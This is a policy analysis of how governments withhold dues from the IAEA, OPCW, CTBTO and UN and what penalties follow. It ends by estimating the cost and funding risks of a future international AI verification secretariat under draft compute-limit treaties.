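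The example budget shows why such a targeted refusal has little direct effect. Suppose state A objects to a team that costs €4 million a year and withholds its 25% share, or €1 million. The organization still receives €199 million and can pay for the whole team by cutting everything else by about half a percent. To stop the team, state A has to persuade the other members to abolish it, or withhold enough to endanger work they value more than the team.

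The $800,000 withheld for inspections was less than 1% of the CTBTO's budget of about $100 million. By May 2007, however, the United States owed $38 million, more than a year and a half of dues. The inspection money withheld since 2002 accounts for at most $4.8 million of that.

Ordinary budget decisions explain most of the rest. The annual bill was about $23 million, but the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million for 2006, citing cuts across its budget. It meant to ask for more the following year but missed an internal deadline. By May 2007, the government had also not sent Vienna $14 million that Congress had approved, and no one could explain why. If the 2007 request was also $14 million, the two shortfalls of about $9 million each and the unsent payment add up to about $32 million.

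A small, deliberate refusal grew into a large debt that nobody seems to have planned. Most of the political appointees responsible were not worried, because the United States would keep receiving the stations' data whether it paid or not. Intelligence officials and some civil servants disagreed, because the CTBTO could put instruments in countries such as China that would not have accepted American ones.

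The withholding hurt the monitoring network more than it hurt on-site inspections. The CTBTO warned that without the money it could not build the last 80 or so stations needed to complete its network, which then had 240. It also could not hire Americans while the debt remained, and the United States lost its vote. After several years of withholding, on-site inspections were still part of the treaty, and the secretariat had continued preparing for them with other members' money. The organization held a large field exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008. The Obama administration, which supported the treaty, later resumed full payment.

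Congress has since taken a similar approach by law. American money can support the monitoring system but not the organization's general costs in Vienna, according to DiNanno's *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

### The UN dues dispute, 1985–2001

The longest dispute was between the United States and the UN. In 1985 Congress passed a law to cut the American contribution from 25% to 20% of the regular budget unless the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The Reagan administration also withheld money for particular programmes.

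In December 1986, the General Assembly agreed that a committee should try to settle the budget by consensus before members voted on it. The UN never adopted weighted voting, but this change gave the United States much of what it wanted, because a large payer could now hold up a budget by refusing to join the consensus. Congress still did not pay in full, and by the 1990s the UN calculated that the United States owed more than $1 billion, much of it for peacekeeping.

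The UN borrowed from its peacekeeping accounts to cover its other bills and delayed repaying countries that had supplied troops. These countries, many of them poor, therefore bore some of the cost of a dispute between the UN and its richest member.

Under a compromise that Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden produced in 1999, Congress would release $926 million in three instalments as the UN met a list of conditions. The most important were a lower American share of the regular budget and a share of peacekeeping no higher than 25%. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. Because other governments had already planned their spending for 2001, the media owner Ted Turner gave about $34 million to ease the change.

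Other members have paid for the three-percentage-point cut in the United States' share of the UN regular budget ever since it was made. At the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, the cut is worth about $104 million a year. The United States got less of what it wanted on peacekeeping, where its share fell but never as far as the cap Congress had set, and is still above it at 26.15%. In 2001 Congress nevertheless released most of the money it had withheld.

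The lower ceiling spread to other organizations that use the UN scale, including the OPCW, but not to the IAEA, where the American base rate is still 25%. Even after 16 years of withholding, the United States had to negotiate its share separately at each organization that had its own rules.

### Russia, China and Iran

In the early 1960s, before the United States began withholding contributions, the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations that they considered unlawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these were expenses of the organization, which members had to share. The two governments still refused, and the other members gave way. In 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that if others could make exceptions to the rule, his government reserved the right to do so too, which gave American supporters of withholding a precedent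 to cite.

Russia has followed the Soviet example by refusing to fund the OPCW team that names those responsible for chemical attacks. The refusal has not stopped the team. Russia's share of the OPCW's dues is only about 2%, so withholding its part of the cost of one small team makes almost no difference to the organization.

The evidence shows that China pays late, but not that it withholds contributions. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Secretary-General blames the UN's cash crisis mainly on the United States and "at times China". However, China usually pays by the end of the year and has not publicly attached a demand to its delays. When it objected to the OPCW's Syria fund, it said so in a statement and then joined the consensus.

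A large contributor can benefit from delaying payment without stating a demand, because other members cannot then easily accuse it of breaking its obligations for political ends. An unexplained delay is also harder for the secretariat to resolve, because staff have no demand to meet.

Governments can also withhold data or access. An inspected state can harm verification more by refusing access than by withholding its contribution. After an accident with a Russian nuclear-powered missile in 2019, a CTBTO monitoring station in Russia stopped transmitting, possibly because Russia wanted to hide information about the fallout. DiNanno also cites a 2020 State Department finding that China often blocked data from its stations. Iran's dues are too small to matter much, but in July 2025 it suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the bombing of its nuclear facilities.

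Iran has used the American arrears against the United States. In Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026), a report by Iranian state media, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi accuses the United States of crippling the OPCW and threatening international security.

### What withholding obtained

| Dispute | What the government wanted | Money involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and IAEA, 1982–83 | Full participation for Israel | Rest of the 1982 dues | Obtained in about five months |
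| United States and OPCW, 2002 | A new Director-General | Threat to dues of about €14 million | Obtained; a tribunal later ruled it unlawful |
| United States and CTBTO, from 2002 | No American money for on-site inspections | $0.8 million a year, within a $38 million debt by 2007 | Inspection work continued |
| United States and UN, 1985–2001 | Votes in proportion to dues, then a lower share | More than $1 billion | Consensus budgeting and a 22% share, but no weighted voting |
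| United States and UNESCO, 2011–2023 | No membership for Palestine | More than $600 million | Palestine remained a member |
| Russia and OPCW, still under way in 2023 | An end to the team that names attackers | Russia's share of the team's cost | The team continued |

The successful demands were ones other members could grant with a single decision: an assurance, a dismissal or a new percentage. The sums at stake were also large enough that losing them would harm the organizations. At the UN, the United States could offer to pay most of its debt in return, so the other members gained something from the agreement.

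Withholding worked poorly against activities that other members wanted. On-site inspections and the OPCW's investigations had enough support to continue without one government's contribution. UNESCO's members had already admitted Palestine as a member, and US law left Washington no smaller concession to ask for.

None of these disputes produced a better inspection method or a more efficient verification programme. The 1986 consensus rule is the closest thing to a management reform in the table. Half a dozen cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the table may omit threats that succeeded early, when governments quietly made concessions before a dispute became public or arrears built up.

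### The case for withholding

Supporters of withholding argue that it makes up for the influence that the voting rules deny the largest payer. The researcher Brett Schaefer (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States owes more for the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets than 184 other countries combined. Its bill for 2026 is about $2.2 billion, while the smallest payers owe less than $40,000 and have the same vote in the General Assembly.

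A legislature may also feel that it cannot responsibly fund an organization it believes to be wasteful. The White House's *Department of State and Other International Programs*, part of the 2027 budget, says that the request "empowers leadership to negotiate with international organizations" and demands that other countries pay their fair share. American officials would have little leverage in those negotiations if they had to pay every bill on 1 January.

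Supporters of withholding can point to recent changes at the UN. Its 2026 regular budget is about 7% lower than its 2025 budget. In March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to reform how members create and review mandates, the tasks they assign to the UN. Peter Yeo (2026), who heads a group that supports the UN in Washington, called the resolution "groundbreaking" in testimony to the same committee. He noted that members have adopted more than 40,000 resolutions and decisions since 1946. The UN was also running out of cash, so it would have had to cut spending whether or not anyone accepted the American arguments. But a cash shortage that forces reform is still pressure, and supporters would say that withholding works this way.

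DiNanno, who became the State Department's under secretary for arms control in 2025, makes a more specific complaint about the CTBTO. He argues that American taxpayers pay twice, because they contribute about $29 million a year to the organization and the Defense Department also pays to run the monitoring stations on American territory. Few if any other countries pay to run their own stations. He proposes that the United States pay only 22% of the cost of its stations and recover the rest from the CTBTO.

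Suppose, for illustration, that those stations cost $20 million a year. The United States would pay $4.4 million and the CTBTO $15.6 million, or 12% of its present budget. Under zero nominal growth, the organization would have to take that money from other stations.

The complaint about fairness has some force, because other hosts do not carry the same cost. But the Defense Department pays for stations in the United States, while the dues help pay for stations in countries where Washington could not build its own. DiNanno's remedy also does not require withholding. Members could agree to credit the cost of self-funded stations against a host's dues, and the United States could pay in full while negotiating that credit.

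Even Grossi, who insists that dues are an obligation, did not find withholding them illogical when he spoke about the UN in August 2026. According to TASS, he added that other large contributors had not offered to replace the American money. They may dislike withholding, but so far they have been unwilling to pay enough to make it ineffective.

### The case against withholding

Some of the sharpest criticism of withholding in 2026 comes from people who share Washington's security aims, such as Stricker at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. If a government considers an organization useful to its security, withholding cash mid-year seems a poor way to get more from it.

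Koblentz and 18 other experts make the argument in more detail in their letter to Rubio, which *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces. They point out that the United States had voted for the OPCW budget it was not paying. That weakens the claim that a large payer must withhold because it has no say. They also list OPCW work that serves American aims, including finding Assad's remaining weapons and responding to almost 14,000 reported Russian uses of chemicals against Ukraine since 2022. The OPCW's financial advisers had warned in July that it might have to start cancelling inspections by mid-August.

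Erath thinks the OPCW was caught up in a general scepticism about international organizations and did nothing to provoke this. If he is right, the organization could reform itself thoroughly and still not be paid. The Jerusalem Post opinion piece *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* adds that continued delay makes the United States and Israel less safe.

Withholding is also imprecise. A finance ministry may want a secretariat to cut administration, but a cash shortage tends to reduce inspectors' travel first. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics also worry that American withholding gives China an opening to take over the financial and political role of the United States.

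In 2007 officials in Vienna feared that the American debt would encourage other countries to stop paying the CTBTO, according to The Washington Times. There is little sign that it did at the time, since the network kept growing. But the more governments accept withholding as a normal way to negotiate, the less any of them can object when a rival does it. An organization can keep operating when Russia withholds its share of one team's costs, but if states A and B in the example both withheld their full dues over different complaints, the organization would lose 45% of its income. A concession to one might also be what the other was refusing to fund.

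## Penalties for not paying

When a member state does not pay the dues it legally owes, the usual penalty is the loss of its vote. At the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW, a member loses its vote only when it owes the equivalent of two years' dues, so a large payer can withhold a great deal of money without penalty.

### The duty to pay

The UN Charter requires members to bear the organization's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". Similarly, the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, requires the Board of Governors to divide the expenses among members using the agreed scale (Statute reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

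The leading legal text on the duty to pay is the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), an advisory opinion that the General Assembly requested in December 1961 after the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping. It concerned the costs of UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. Opponents of the charges argued that only the Security Council could act on peace and security, and that the General Assembly could not require members to pay for carrying out its recommendations.

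The International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the organization. The Charter refers to "the budget" without limiting it to administration, and the Assembly had budgeted for peace and security every year since 1947. The Charter reserves only coercive action for the Security Council, and the judges did not regard either force as coercive. They added that once the Assembly divides an expense among the members, each member must pay its share.

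The court also said that money spent outside the UN's purposes would not count as an expense of the organization. But if an action seems appropriate for one of those purposes, the court presumes that it is within the UN's powers. Members may still have to share the cost even if the wrong UN body ordered the action.

The opinion was not binding. The court distinguished three questions: what counts as an expense, how the Assembly divides it among members, and what members must then do. The Assembly had asked only the first, so the judges' statement about the duty to pay was part of their reasoning rather than their formal answer.

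### Refusing to pay for unlawful spending

Lawyers still disagree about whether a state may refuse to pay for spending it considers unlawful. The Dutch scholar Henry Schermers wrote that it is hard to establish a duty to fund illegal spending, but "equally hard to accept that each State may subjectively decide" what is illegal (quoted in Zoller, 1987, *The “Corporate Will” of the United Nations*). The UN Charter has no procedure for settling the question.

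In 1978 the US State Department's legal adviser concluded that members must pay the amounts the Assembly assesses, apparently without exception. Two years later the United States began withholding money, at first only from particular programmes. In December 1982, President Reagan refused to pay towards a commission preparing for the new law of the sea treaty. He argued that its costs were not proper UN expenses, which was at least the kind of legal argument the court had left open.

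The 1985 law that cut American payments until the UN changed its voting rules did not depend on any claim that the spending was illegal. *International Law and U.S. Withholding of Payments to International Organizations* (Nelson, 1986) quotes Vernon Walters, the American ambassador to the UN, who warned that withholding such a large sum could raise the question of a "material breach" of the Charter.

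The legal dispute therefore covers only a small part of the money that governments withhold. Russia can try to use this dispute because it calls the OPCW's investigation team illegitimate. The American refusal to fund on-site inspections at the CTBTO had a weaker legal basis, because the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) instructs the organization to prepare for such inspections.

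*Death By A Thousand Cuts*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that in 2026 the United States set conditions for releasing more than $4 billion in unpaid UN contributions. The conditions concerned staff benefits, senior posts, peacekeeping missions and a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. On 30 April, António Guterres replied that dues were a treaty obligation and "non-negotiable".

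The founders of an AI verification secretariat could limit legal disputes by requiring members to pay first and challenge the spending afterwards. A tribunal could then order a refund if it found the spending unlawful. The IAEA's Statute already refers unresolved disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, although no member is known to have used this route to collect unpaid dues. A tribunal would help with a dispute like Russia's, but not with a government that accepts that the bill is lawful and still doesn't pay.

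### When a member loses its vote

| Body | A member loses its vote when | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| UN (Charter, Article 19) | its arrears reach its dues for the previous two full years | General Assembly |
| IAEA (Statute, Article XIX) | its arrears reach its dues for the previous two years | General Conference |
| OPCW (Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII(8)) | its arrears reach its dues for the previous two full years | Conference of all members |
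| CTBTO (1996 resolution) | it has not paid a bill in full within 365 days of receiving it | Preparatory Commission |

The CTBTO's stricter rule applies only until the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* enters into force, when the treaty's two-year threshold will replace it.

In the example budget, state A owes €50 million a year, so its threshold is €100 million. It can keep its vote indefinitely while owing almost all of that:

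| Year | New bill | State A pays | Arrears after the year ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50 million | €0 | €50 million |
| 2 | €50 million | €1 million | €99 million |
| 3 | €50 million | €50 million | €99 million |
| Every later year | €50 million | €50 million | €99 million |

The organization has permanently lost the equivalent of six months' spending. State A can also delay each new payment until 31 December without adding to its arrears. Just before each payment, it owes €149 million, or almost three years' dues, and can still vote.

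A state that withholds money for only one programme is even less likely to lose its vote. If state A refuses only its €1 million share of an inspection team each year, its debt will take 100 years to reach the threshold. Zoller wrote in 1987 that countries withholding money for particular UN activities had kept their votes because their debts were too small.

Article 19 now mainly affects countries in political or economic trouble. In 2025, 42 of the UN's 193 members did not pay in full, according to figures in *UN liquidity crisis*, an analysis by ISHR, a human rights organization in Geneva. By May 2026, only four countries owed enough for Article 19 to apply: Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela, which owed nearly 16 years' dues.

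The United States owed $1.5 billion to the UN's regular budget, or 181% of its 2025 dues. If it had paid nothing in 2026, its debt would have reached about $2.3 billion by January 2027, well above the threshold of roughly $1.6 billion for losing its vote. The payments it had made or planned by August would bring the debt down to about $1.4 billion. This is consistent with paying enough to keep its vote, but doesn't prove that this was the motive. The UN also counts peacekeeping dues, so the exact threshold is different.

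Members may also hesitate to enforce the rule against a powerful state. By 1964 the Soviet Union's peacekeeping debts were large enough for it to lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding almost all of that year's session without formal votes, and in 1965 the United States stopped trying to apply the penalty. Zoller cites the American scholar Thomas Franck, who suggested that the Soviet Union may have won "an effective 'right' not to pay".

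### The loss of the American vote in 2007

The CTBTO applied its rule to its largest payer, the United States, which lost its vote in the Preparatory Commission in May 2007 after missing the 365-day payment deadline. The United States had been withholding money for on-site inspections since 2002, so on a literal reading of the rule it should have lost its vote much earlier. The secretariat may have credited each American payment to the oldest unpaid bill, a common practice in international organizations. The United States would then have stayed within the deadline until its total debt exceeded about a year's dues.

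Losing its vote had little effect on Washington, because the Commission tries to decide everything by consensus. If that fails, the chair waits 24 hours before allowing a vote, and decisions on matters of substance need a two-thirds majority. One vote rarely changes the outcome under these rules, and a government without a vote can still lobby the others.

The administration's budget request for 2008 would not have settled the debt. According to The Washington Times, the administration asked Congress for $18 million, $5 million less than one year's bill. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, urged Congress to add $10 million so that the United States could vote again.

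The United States resumed full payment only under President Obama, which suggests that the change of government mattered more than the loss of its vote. The penalty may have helped officials who already wanted to pay, since they could point to a specific consequence of leaving the debt unpaid. But it did not change the views of those who thought the organization was not worth the money.

### Waivers and payment plans

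All four bodies can let a member vote despite its debts if conditions beyond its control kept it from paying. São Tomé and Príncipe could vote at the UN in 2026 under this exception. A war or a banking collapse can qualify. A legislature's refusal to approve the money is harder to excuse, because the legislature is part of the state.

Waivers can become political when a vote is close. In July 2020, about 73 CTBTO members had no vote because they had not paid their dues, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Begins Leadership Selection Process*. The organization was about to choose between its head, Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, and an Australian challenger, Robert Floyd. The Group of 77 wanted all members to vote. The Arms Control Association's *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader* reports that several European governments, some of which backed Floyd, insisted that only members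 that had paid should vote.

The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* reports that 29 members asked for exceptions, while PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) puts the number at 25. The members restored the votes of only nine, from a list that Canada proposed and the United States supported. Proposals to restore the votes of all the applicants, or of 15 of them, failed to win a two-thirds majority. The penalty was meant to get members to pay, but it led to a dispute over who could vote for the organization's head.

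Payment plans avoid some of this bargaining. The IAEA and the OPCW can restore the vote of a member that agrees to pay its old debts in instalments and keeps up with its new bills. Suppose a small member of the example organization owes €20,000 a year and is three years behind. Under a five-year plan, it would get its vote back as long as it paid €32,000 a year on schedule, with €12,000 going to the old debt and €20,000 to new dues.

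These arrangements work best for governments that want to pay but cannot do so at once. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to End the United Nations’ Current Financial Crisis* argues that the UN's present problem is mainly that major contributors that can afford their dues are not paying them for political reasons. A payment plan helps these contributors mainly when a new government wants to clear the debts it inherited.

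### Stronger penalties

After the UN changed its surplus rule in June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on members to explore new ways to hold governments to account for unpaid dues. But changing a founding treaty is difficult. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute, for example, needs a two-thirds majority at the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members (120 of 180). Any member unwilling to accept it may withdraw. A new secretariat could write stronger penalties into its rules from the start, but the largest payers would have to agree to them.

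A *shorter deadline* would limit how much a state can withhold before losing its vote. With the CTBTO's 365-day deadline, state A could owe at most about €50 million before that happened, compared with €99 million in old debts alone under the two-year rule. But it could still pay nine or ten months late every year without penalty. A six-month deadline would penalize such delays, but it would also penalize many small members and governments whose budgets start late in the year. The experience of 2007 suggests that a shorter deadline would not make a state pay or leave if it does not value its vote.

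*Interest* would be more effective against habitual lateness, because it would give a finance ministry that pays late for convenience a reason to pay earlier. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, charges interest on overdue contributions at rates that rise to 6% a year. At that rate, state A would owe €2.25 million for paying its €50 million nine months late. If it borrows at 4%, the delay saves it €1.5 million in borrowing costs, so paying late would cost it €750,000 overall.

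A government that refuses to pay its dues would probably refuse to pay the interest too. But interest would make it harder for state A to stay just below the two-year threshold. If the rules counted interest as arrears, state A's €99 million debt would pass €100 million in about two months. State A would then have to pay about €6 million a year in interest to keep its vote. The telecommunication union's experience may not fully apply, because its members choose how much they contribute, within limits, so a government that dislikes its bill can reduce it without breaking the rules.

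The World Anti-Doping Agency, which sets the drug-testing rules for international sport, penalizes non-payment with the *loss of council seats*. A country that has not paid its dues cannot have a representative on the agency's board or executive committee. In 2024 the United States withheld its dues of about $3.6 million in a dispute over the agency's handling of positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. The American official on the executive committee lost his seat in January 2025, but the United States continued to withhold the money and demand an independent audit.

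The IAEA has no such rule. Its Board reserves seats for the members with the most advanced nuclear technology, whether or not they have paid. A seat on a small council is worth more than one vote among 180 or 190, so a government that wants to influence the budget could be persuaded to pay by the threat of losing its seat. But a government that already says it has too little influence could use the loss of its seat as another reason not to pay.

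*Loss of access to data* would deprive governments of the benefit they value most. If the CTBTO had been able to cut off American access in 2007, intelligence officials who relied on stations in other countries would have had a strong reason to press for payment. The CTBTO's 1996 resolution, under which states would receive a set amount of data services free and pay for anything extra, is a limited precedent. The IAEA can go further and suspend all the privileges of a member that persistently violates its Statute, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote.

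Cutting off a non-paying state completely would be risky for a verification agreement. A state that could not see the evidence about its rivals might stop believing that they were complying, and it could retaliate by blocking data from stations on its own territory. An AI verification secretariat could instead suspend extra services, such as custom analysis and training, while continuing to send every member the main inspection findings. This would put less pressure on the state to pay, but would also give it less reason to leave.

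If state A left, the organization would lose €50 million in dues every year, which would exceed A's €99 million debt after two years. Inspections in A could also end. An IAEA member that withdraws still owes its dues for that year, but nothing for later years. Penalties can therefore make delay more expensive for a government that wants to remain a member, but a government willing to leave can escape all of them.

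## What an AI verification secretariat would cost and who would pay

No AI verification secretariat exists yet, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction.

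The draft limits the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

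### Funding in the treaty drafts

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related draft, *Article III*, with quite different funding rules.

| | Scher and colleagues, Article III | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Article III |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes dues | Executive Council members only | All parties |
| Scale of assessments | Set by the Executive Council | Derived from the UN scale, with a floor and a ceiling set by the Executive Council |
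| Who adopts the budget | Executive Council, by consensus | Conference of all parties, with one vote each |
| Voluntary contributions | No provision | Allowed for AI safety research and training |
| Size of the budget | No figure | No figure |
| Penalty for unpaid dues | None | None |

The MIRI draft gives the two largest payers the control they lack at the IAEA and the OPCW, since nobody can outvote them on the budget. But it leaves the organization with no income besides their contributions. If the United States and China split the €200 million example budget equally and one of them stopped paying, the secretariat would lose half its budget. If both paid on 1 October, it would have no money for the first nine months of the year. The Council can reprimand a country that violates the agreement, but it acts by consensus, so a debtor with a seat could probably block its own reprimand.

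The website's draft spreads the cost among the parties. At current UN rates, the United States and China would together owe about 42%. But the other parties could outvote them on the budget, and the 15-member Council could set the ceiling on a single country's share by majority vote. A large payer could therefore object, as American critics of the UN do, that it pays the most but has little say in decisions.

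An article in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, recommends penalties for non-payment, with some flexibility for members that cannot pay in full. It also recommends that an international AI organization be able to carry out its core functions even if every donor withdrew. The website's draft nearly meets the second recommendation, because its voluntary contributions would pay for research and training, not inspections. Neither funding article includes penalties for non-payment.

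The technical literature deals mainly with how to verify an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) does not cover enforcement or benefit sharing, and it assumes "substantial political will". The record of the IAEA and the OPCW suggests that political will when a treaty is signed does not guarantee prompt payment decades later.

### An estimate from existing costs

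Lawfare's article compares 20 international organizations and finds that their costs vary widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but does no inspections, has a budget of about $10 million a year, and an organization with inspectors would need far more.

The estimate below is illustrative and does not come from any of the proposals. It is based on the costs of existing verification bodies and assumes 200 inspected sites in the low case and 500 in the high case. It treats dollars and euros as equal where doing so adds less error than the other assumptions.

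*Inspectors.* The IAEA's verification programme costs €171.4 million a year and has about 800 staff, including analysts and support staff. That is €214,000 per staff member, including travel and ordinary equipment. The MIRI draft requires continuous on-site verification of AI chips, which could combine inspectors with cameras and power meters. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At the IAEA's average cost, two inspectors per site would cost €86 million a year for 200 sites and €214 million for 500. Keeping two people on duty day and night would take about ten staff per site, raising the cost for 200 sites to €428 million. The costs of analysts and administrators are counted separately under other headings below.

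*Challenge inspections*, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, are cheap by comparison. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country. Twenty visits each in the United States and China would cost €1.2 million in total at €31,000 per visit, roughly what an OPCW industry inspection costs. A hundred visits in five countries would cost €5.7 million at the IAEA's average of €57,000 per field activity.

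The secretariat would need specialists to read training code, test models and decide which training methods are safe to allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so the secretariat would compete with rich employers for a small pool of people. Hiring 100 specialists at €300,000 each would cost €30 million a year, and hiring 250 at €600,000 each would cost €150 million. Governments could lend experts free of charge, but most of them would come from the countries under inspection.

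The CTBTO spends roughly $430,000 a year on each of its 300 or so stations and laboratories, including processing their data. For monitoring equipment, the high case assumes €400,000 per site, or €200 million in total, and the low case assumes €100,000 per site, or €20 million in total.

These sums do not include the cost of devices on individual chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), analyse more than 20 verification mechanisms, including sensors attached to AI chips. If the inspected sites held the equivalent of 4 million H100s, and fitting each chip with a sensor cost 1% of its price, the bill would be $1.25 billion, more than all the other costs together. The MIRI draft does not assign this cost to anyone. If chip owners or manufacturers paid it, the dues would not have to cover it.

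The secretariat could check a company's declaration by rerunning part of the work on secure computers. A thousand H100s, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, could repeat the largest permitted training run in 12 days. Spread over four years, the chips would cost about $8 million a year. Power, buildings and security might cost the same again, bringing the total to about €15 million a year. Five thousand chips, enough to repeat a thousandth of the work done on 4 million chips, would cost about €75 million a year on the same basis.

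*Research.* The MIRI draft puts the Technical Body in charge of developing better monitoring technology. It cites an estimate that secure monitoring devices inside chips are two to five years away. The range of €20 million to €80 million for this work is an assumption. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It calls for a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund such research separately, so that it stays independent.

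| Cost per year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | €86 million | €214 million |
| Challenge inspections | €1 million | €6 million |
| Specialists | €30 million | €150 million |
| Monitoring equipment | €20 million | €200 million |
| Secure computing | €15 million | €75 million |
| Research | €20 million | €80 million |
| Administration (one-fifth of the above) | €34 million | €145 million |
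| Total | €206 million | €870 million |

The low total is close to the example budget. The number of sites affects the cost most, and it is partly a political choice, because the MIRI draft lets the Technical Body order countries to move their chips into fewer facilities. Neither total includes the cost of moving or buying those chips, or the intelligence work governments would do themselves.

These sums are small compared with those in the industry under inspection. A single data centre with 100,000 H100s contains chips worth about $3.1 billion, roughly three times the high estimate. But members may still fail to pay a small bill, as the unpaid American dues at the OPCW show.

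### The largest payers would host most of the inspected sites

The IAEA carries out most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, its two largest contributors, accept inspections only at facilities they offer. An AI secretariat would do much of its work in those two countries, because most frontier AI development happens there.

A government could then reduce scrutiny of its own companies by paying late. Suppose state A hosts 100 of the 200 sites and withholds its €50 million. The secretariat loses a quarter of its income and, if it cuts all inspections equally, makes a quarter fewer visits in A. The unpaid bill looks like a budget delay, whereas refusing entry to an inspector would be an open violation. State B might still suspect that A is avoiding inspections and restrict access to its own sites in return.

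The OPCW's history is a reason to doubt that this would happen. The United States was its largest payer while inspectors oversaw the destruction of American chemical weapons, and it paid extra for those inspections. If the secretariat ran short of money, states A and B would each lose information about the other's data centres, so each would have a reason to keep paying as long as it worried about the other.

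The MIRI draft adds a stronger incentive to pay, because a government that underfunded the inspectors could lose far more than it saved. If the Technical Body cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. If chips last four years, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a month wastes about $65 million of their purchase price, more than state A's dues for the whole year.

The draft's own rules weaken that threat. Every Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so State A could block an order to switch off its own chips. The secretariat would also need inspectors to confirm that the chips were off, and it might not be able to pay them. Smaller countries would lose most, because the draft provides for the United States and China to run their own verification programmes alongside the common one.

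### The work may change faster than the budget

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. An AI secretariat with a two-year budget like the OPCW's could end the period searching for groups of chips one-ninth the size it had planned for.

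The secretariat's work would also start as soon as the treaty entered into force. Countries would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate their chips, and the secretariat would check their work as they went. If the treaty took effect on 1 January and its only two payers followed the American budget calendar, that deadline would pass five months before the first payment.

The treaty, however, is supposed to stop this kind of progress by restricting research into more efficient training. If the restrictions work, the secretariat's task will become more stable. Much of the cost is also predictable, because a data centre needs inspectors whatever the current limit is. The head of the Technical Body could create or close divisions without waiting for a new budget, although this would take staff and money from other work, as the IAEA found after Fukushima.

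Governments also have good reason to refuse open-ended funding. Under the draft, the head of the Technical Body can tighten the limits on training for 30 days without the Council's approval if delay would be dangerous. If spending rose automatically with each change, an international official could enlarge the organization's duties and oblige members to pay for them. Governments would probably accept rapid decisions more readily on safety than on spending.

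### A few months without monitoring

The MIRI draft includes estimates of how quickly chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

In the example budget, states A and B paid late, which left the secretariat without cash for about ten weeks. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training. That is 600 times the limit and 200 times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in late 2024.

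Nuclear inspectors who return after a gap in inspections can measure the plutonium that remains and compare it with the records. AI inspectors would find the same number of chips as before, even if the owner had used them to train an illegal model. The owner could also have copied the model elsewhere, in which case switching off the chips would no longer contain it.

Some monitoring would still continue during a cash shortage. Cameras and power meters can keep recording without inspectors on site, and large data centres are visible to satellites. The United States and China would also have their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as guesses and set them below the level at which they expect danger. Some existing models exceed 10^24 FLOP, so a short breach might produce nothing new.

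These objections are convincing for a small breach of a few days, but weaker for a ten-week gap at one of the largest sites, where the secretariat would depend on unmaintained equipment and on intelligence that rivals might not share. The harm would depend on how dangerous a much larger model would be, and experts disagree about that.

### How the UN's AI panel is financed

The closest existing body to an AI verification secretariat is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess research on non-military AI. They cannot inspect a data centre or demand information from a company, so the panel costs much less to run than a verification body would.

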